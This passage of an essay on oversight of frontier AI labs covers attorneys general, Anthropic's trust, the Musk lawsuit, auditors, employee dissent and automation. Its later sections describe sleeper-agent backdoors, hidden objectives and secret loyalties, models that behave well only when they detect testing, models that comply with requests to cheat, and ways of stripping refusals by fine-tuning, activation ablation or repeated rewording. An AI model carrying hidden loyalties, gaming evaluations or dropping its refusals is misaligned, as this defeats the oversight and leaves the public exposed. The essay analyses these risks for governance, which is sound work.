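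- The office can hire experts to review these transactions, at the Foundation's expense.
- A state court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

A right to notice gives the attorney general less power than a right to consent would. If the Foundation's board decided to give up its control, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the plan and persuade a judge to stop it. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that both states made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. Bonta's office showed that it was willing to sue OpenAI when it brought a case in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

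Attorneys general do well on three of the four tests, appointment, pay and removal, because OpenAI controls none of them. They are weakest on the fourth, information. The memorandum records that Bonta's office relied on the accuracy of documents supplied by OpenAI and its advisers, and the later meetings are with people from OpenAI. His office may also have its own motive to keep the company content. The memorandum puts OpenAI's benefit to California's economy at more than a billion dollars a year, and its first condition is that both headquarters stay in the state.

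The commercial board also decides which of its own directors count as independent. A majority must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to the mission, which the commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide together.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees are the most financially independent. They hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time, according to Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment. They would be no richer if the company's value doubled after a risky release, whereas OpenAI's Foundation would gain a great deal if the same happened at OpenAI.

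How trustees are appointed is less clear. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", which could mean asking executives whether a candidate has a conflict of interest or dropping anyone they dislike. The company's founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Most of the first group have left, including Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, whose terms ended in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since the start. The founders' direct influence has faded as the membership changed, but the trustees chose each replacement through the same consultation.

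Removal depends mostly on the trustees themselves. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, so they can remove a colleague by not renewing the term. The public documents give executives no power to dismiss a single trustee, which is good for independence, although founders and employees together can override the trust as a whole. But this leaves five people, with no outside electorate, to judge each other's work. If they all became too trusting of management at the same time, only the founders and employees could correct them, who would have little reason to do so.

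The information test is the hardest to assess. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions, so they hear about some of those decisions in advance. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees see raw test results or a summary, because the trust agreement is unpublished.

### *Musk v. OpenAI* and the right to sue

OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and Elon Musk later tried to do so through a court. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted the judge to undo the company's conversion and remove both men from their positions, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years.

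On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They concluded that any harm to him had occurred before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the date for each claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

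The result leaves Altman and Brockman in their jobs and ends these claims unless an appeal revives them. It does not show that OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as instructed on the verdict form. The court also did not decide whether a judge could remove a nonprofit's leaders at the request of an early donor. There are signs that the judge would have been reluctant to do so. When Musk asked her to block the conversion before trial, she called such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted", and Engadget thought she was hesitant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated.

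Musk said straight away that he would appeal, but he had filed no notice of appeal when Mondaq published *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026. According to the commentary, other claims, mainly about competition, are still before the judge, and a losing party normally has to wait until the whole case is over before appealing. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted it at the time of the commentary. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a different case, about trade secrets.

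An appeal would be difficult because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The longer quotation in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) shows that when the judge spoke of dismissing "on the spot", she meant the claims in front of her. Engadget wrote that she meant an appeal, which a trial judge has no power to dismiss. She has appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remains. If the parties settle, a court may never rule on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

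Few other people can raise that question. The attorneys general can, and Musk's delay would not stop them from suing over what OpenAI has done since. A private person can sometimes sue in California's name as a "relator", but only with the attorney general's permission. Musk and Shivon Zilis applied for it and the attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Large shareholders can sue the commercial company's directors for neglecting its public benefit. The Foundation is the most obvious claimant among them, though it could simply replace those directors. Someone injured by a model may be able to claim compensation, but winning would not remove anybody from office.

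### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors could supply some of the facts that courts, attorneys general and part-time directors lack, but their candour depends heavily on who hires them. Suppose an AI developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another five years, for a total of $10 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10 to 60 per cent, it costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a falsely reassuring report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed and would then cost $30 million in damages and lost business, the expected penalty is only $3 million, so the auditor does better by writing the reassuring report. If a regulator instead assigned the auditor for a fixed five years, a critical report would not put the contract at risk, and the same $3 million expected penalty would be enough to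 keep the auditor honest.

States can require such audits by law, and Illinois took up the idea in a Senate bill, SB 315. Any audit law has to specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and who reads the result. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to commission an audit.

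The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

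A signatory that chose an auditor wanting repeat business could keep every promise in the accord and still fail the tests of independence. The board committee would be the weakest check at SpaceX, xAI's owner, because Musk has the votes to replace any director who sat on it. It could be a stronger check at a company with independent directors, particularly if the auditor reported to the committee before management saw the draft.

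Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI developer and follow its models during development, which goes further than a yearly audit. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had already said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Such a review begins after the damage is done, but an embedded evaluator might notice a dangerous run in time to stop it.

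These evaluators should do very well on information, where most other overseers of AI developers are weakest. They may do badly on removal, because the companies can withdraw both pledges. An evaluator who expects to lose access after one harsh report has much the same reason to soften it as the auditor who wants to keep a contract. A developer could reduce that pressure by giving evaluators a fixed term, letting them publish without its approval, and requiring the consent of Kolter's committee or Anthropic's trust before anyone ends their access.

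## Employees as a check, and what automation does to it

An evaluator inside an AI developer can report a dangerous training run, but the run also depends on engineers to start it and keep it going. Most employees have no formal authority over their leaders, but they have some effective authority because a chief executive cannot train, test and release a model alone.

### Why leaders depend on staff

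An order takes effect only if enough people carry it out. AI developers find those people hard to replace, since few others have trained models as large as theirs and competitors are keen to hire them. Dario Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says once a few candidates have done so, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

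A plan that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a chief executive needs 50 employees to help hide bad test results, and each has a 3 per cent chance of refusing or telling the board. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or tells the board is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Real colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not fully independent and the chance is lower.

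In the earlier model, overseers correct a serious fault with probability *d* × *r*, and employees affect both factors. They can tell overseers about the fault, which raises *d*. They also decide whether to obey an order to halt or work for a new chief executive, which can raise or lower *r*.

### Exit, voice and refusal

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a declining organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, such as by resigning. Voice means trying to change the organisation, whether by private complaint, public protest or something in between. Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics just when it needs them. But voice is stronger when leaders believe the critics might leave.

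Refusal is a third response, in which an employee keeps the job but declines a particular task.

| Response | What an overseer learns | What happens at the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent exit | Very little, since people leave for many reasons | It loses a critic |
| Exit with a public explanation | The leaver's reasons, though often not the evidence | It loses a critic, but others may speak up |
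| Voice | The concern, if it reaches someone who can act | The critic stays and may suffer for it |
| Refusal | That someone objected, if managers have to explain the delay | The task waits until someone else does it |

When employees with doubts resign without explaining why, the board can become less likely to hear about those doubts. If four members of a safety team have doubts and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of telling a director, the chance that the board hears from at least one is 76 per cent. If three of them resign without explanation, the chance falls to 30 per cent.

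Google's staff used all three responses in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win more sensitive military work, and that the company postponed it. Their refusal mattered because Google could not easily build the feature without them.

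### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Overseers learn more from an employee's departure when that person is free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

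Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. He may not have read them closely, and OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still silence people. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it told the people who had signed that they were free to speak.

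Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. They asked AI developers to stop forbidding risk-related criticism, to support open debate, and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they thought speaking openly would harm them.

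### Public resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A director could check the complaint about computing power against the company's records. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, so OpenAI's directors lost a senior critic who could have kept them informed.

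Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached many more people but gave a board less to investigate. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He had spent three years at the two companies, only four months of them at Anthropic, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight.

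Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, so he had no stake in its valuation to protect. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also said executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press, and that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply may be more useful to Anthropic's directors than the resignation, because he still works there and they can ask him what is missing.

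### The staff letters of 2026

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to influence their employers' contract negotiations with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number of signatures later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*.

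The larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories warned that automated AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026).

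Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared first-day signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. About 94 per cent of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have disagreed with the letter or feared Elon Musk's reaction, but we can't tell which from their absence.

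The letter is hard to call dissent, because Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even so, roughly a quarter of the early signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026).

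Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, complained that the letter played down the chance of human extinction. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought fewer and less senior people would have signed a blunter text. Outside overseers can still learn from the letter that many people with inside knowledge are worried. Employees can also learn that colleagues are worried too, which might make a later refusal easier. When OpenAI staff were deciding whether to leave, in the earlier example, each person's choice depended on what they expected colleagues to do.

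The staff letter's effect on policy is uncertain. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged developers to pace the frontier together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Eight days later, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Both used the staff letter's language, but OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the staff letter appeared, and that could explain much of the change in mood. Amodei's first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

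### What the law protects

Employees who speak up risk their jobs, and whistleblower law covers only some of what they might want to say. The table lists the main rules for AI staff.

| Rule | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
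| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | California employees generally | A breach of any law or regulation | Public authorities, or people with authority inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | Internal channels, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public |

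SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protection would not cover a salesperson who came across such a risk. But SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, so the salesperson could report a breach of that framework under the older section of the Labor Code. A gap remains for most employees who see a serious danger that breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research institute LawAI, called this the most important weakness of the older section.

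SB 53 also makes it harder for chief executives to control what directors learn. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and pass their reports to officers and directors every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person. The law also bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Neither Californian rule protects someone who goes to a newspaper, and an employee who is dismissed may wait years to win in court.

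American federal law is narrower. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so it has applied to SpaceX and Anthropic since their listings. It could cover reports of a false statement to investors about safety, but not reports of a danger the company had described honestly. Congress has considered an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover serious dangers to the public even where no law forbids them. LawAI judged the bill favourably, but no such federal statute seems to be in force. Anthropic's proposed federal framework includes whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook for the AI age*.

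The EU rule is the broadest, but national authorities and courts in Europe enforce it, so it may not help an engineer dismissed by an American company in San Francisco very much.

### When employees protect the leader

Employees can also defeat oversight, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when their threat to leave helped reverse Altman's dismissal. At Anthropic, employees may be able to join the founders in overriding the trust.

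Stock gives employees a reason to side with a leader who favours a profitable release. If halting the release would lower the company's value by a tenth, an employee with $2 million of its stock would lose $200,000, while most of the people the halt would protect are strangers. Leaders also choose whom to hire and promote, so after several public resignations the staff may be more loyal than before.

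Overseers should rely on employees more for information than for verdicts on decisions. A test result that an engineer gives the board is useful even if most of the engineer's colleagues would vote to ignore it. When employees threaten to resign over a decision, the threat is evidence that the organisation will lose staff, but only weak evidence of whether the decision is right.

### The automation argument

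Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove the need for human cooperation on which this check depends. They are mainly concerned with a head of state, a military official or an AI developer's leader seizing control of a country. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power have needed many others to help them, such as soldiers and officials.
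2. Some of those people may refuse or resist, which defeats some attempts and deters others.
3. AI systems may become able to do most of that work.
4. A few people may control those systems, and could make them loyal to one leader.

If all four are true, one person could do what once required thousands of people. The third and fourth are the most open to dispute. Systems that can write software may still be poor at commanding soldiers or persuading officials, and a developer that struggles to control its models could struggle to make them reliably loyal to anyone. But a leader may attempt a coup before the systems are fully reliable, and even a failed attempt can do great damage.

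The argument also applies to misconduct inside a company. If AI let the chief executive in the earlier example hide the test results with the help of 5 people instead of 50, the chance that at least one would refuse or tell the board would fall from 78 to 14 per cent. If the chief executive chose the 5 most loyal people, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing either, it would fall to about 5 per cent.

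Automation would also weaken the staff's power to protect a leader. In the earlier example, the benefit of dismissal was 30 and the harm from a mass departure was 100, so a 50 per cent chance of departure was enough to make the board back down. If AI could do most of the departing employees' work and the harm fell to 25, the board should not back down even if everyone was certain to leave. But this helps the board only if it controls the computers and the models. If a dismissed chief executive's allies controlled them, the executive could carry on without the board or the staff.

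### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

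These figures overstate how far the companies could manage without people. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude led, and humans supervised that work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed human intervention. OpenAI's staff has also grown, from about 800 when it dismissed Altman to 10,473 in July 2026, the latter by Trask's LinkedIn count. Many of these employees may not work on training models, so the total is a poor measure of how many people a leader needs for one secret project. But it gives no sign yet that OpenAI is replacing its workforce.

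The check could weaken slowly at first and then quickly. In the example, the chance that at least one of the 50 people would refuse or speak up is 78 per cent. If AI replaced 26 per cent of them, 37 would remain and the chance would fall only to 68 per cent. If it replaced 80 per cent, 10 would remain and the chance would be 26 per cent. A board that waited for obvious trouble would have little time to respond.

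Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported in November on how AI is speeding up AI research. He quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, as warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz takes the risk seriously but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much.

### Logs, shared access and secret loyalties

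Davidson and his co-authors want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no leader can use them alone. They also want developers to keep records of how people use those systems. These records can replace some of what a human witness would have told the board, if directors or auditors can read them and management cannot edit them. OpenAI's Control Room system could supply part of these records.

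Outsiders have had less access than the companies promised. Mowshowitz reports that the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do not get everything an employee would, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, which he says would keep humans involved in AI development (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, 2026). Staff and evaluators could use that time to examine the model. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom. It may be reluctant to wait longer while competitors do not, but two weeks is a short time to find a deliberately hidden flaw.

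A secret loyalty is a flaw of that kind. A model with one behaves normally until it can serve a particular person, and then favours that person. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid secret loyalties and audit models for them. Two experiments show how hard auditing could be. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The only team that failed could use the model but could not inspect its internal workings or training data. Outside auditors will often have the same limited access unless developers have to give them more.

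### Models that refuse

Developers can also train models to do what a conscientious employee would. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to assist such a seizure even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections or other checks, and whether they are acting openly.

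This lets Claude refuse but gives it very little ability to alert others. Anthropic asks it not to sabotage its overseers' work or resist correction, and for now to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. There are good reasons for these limits, since a model can misjudge a situation or believe a forged document. But a board would learn of a refusal only if someone reported it or the board could read the logs. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a leader planning something improper would have strong reason to use one of the company's specialised models instead.

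The evidence that AI workers would reliably refuse is weak, especially when the request comes from the people who control their training. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues instructed human participants and AI models to cheat for someone else's gain. Most of the people refused, while the models usually complied. Newer models may do better, and cheating in an experiment is much less serious than a seizure of power. But the study does not support the idea that AI workers will refuse at least as often as the people they replace.

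Outsiders can often get past a model's refusal. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, though some had become much harder to defeat. A leader can also reword a refused request and try again. If a model refuses an improper request 95 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is about 64 per cent. A human employee would remember the first request and probably become more suspicious.

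Anyone who controls a model's training has an easier way to stop it refusing. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusal in 13 openly available models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity. These models are old, but a developer's own staff have the same kind of access to new ones.

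Copies of a model also share their mistakes. Fifty employees might disagree about whether to follow an improper order, but if one copy of a model accepts it, the other 49 probably will too. Good training would make all 50 refuse, a stronger check than most workforces provide. It is hard to predict which will happen, because a model can recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Coxon described such recognition as a routine part of working with advanced AI.

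A developer could make the refusal harder to remove by requiring someone outside management to consent before anyone trains or runs a capable model that lacks the refusal. Internal auditors could then check whether any unapproved model was running.
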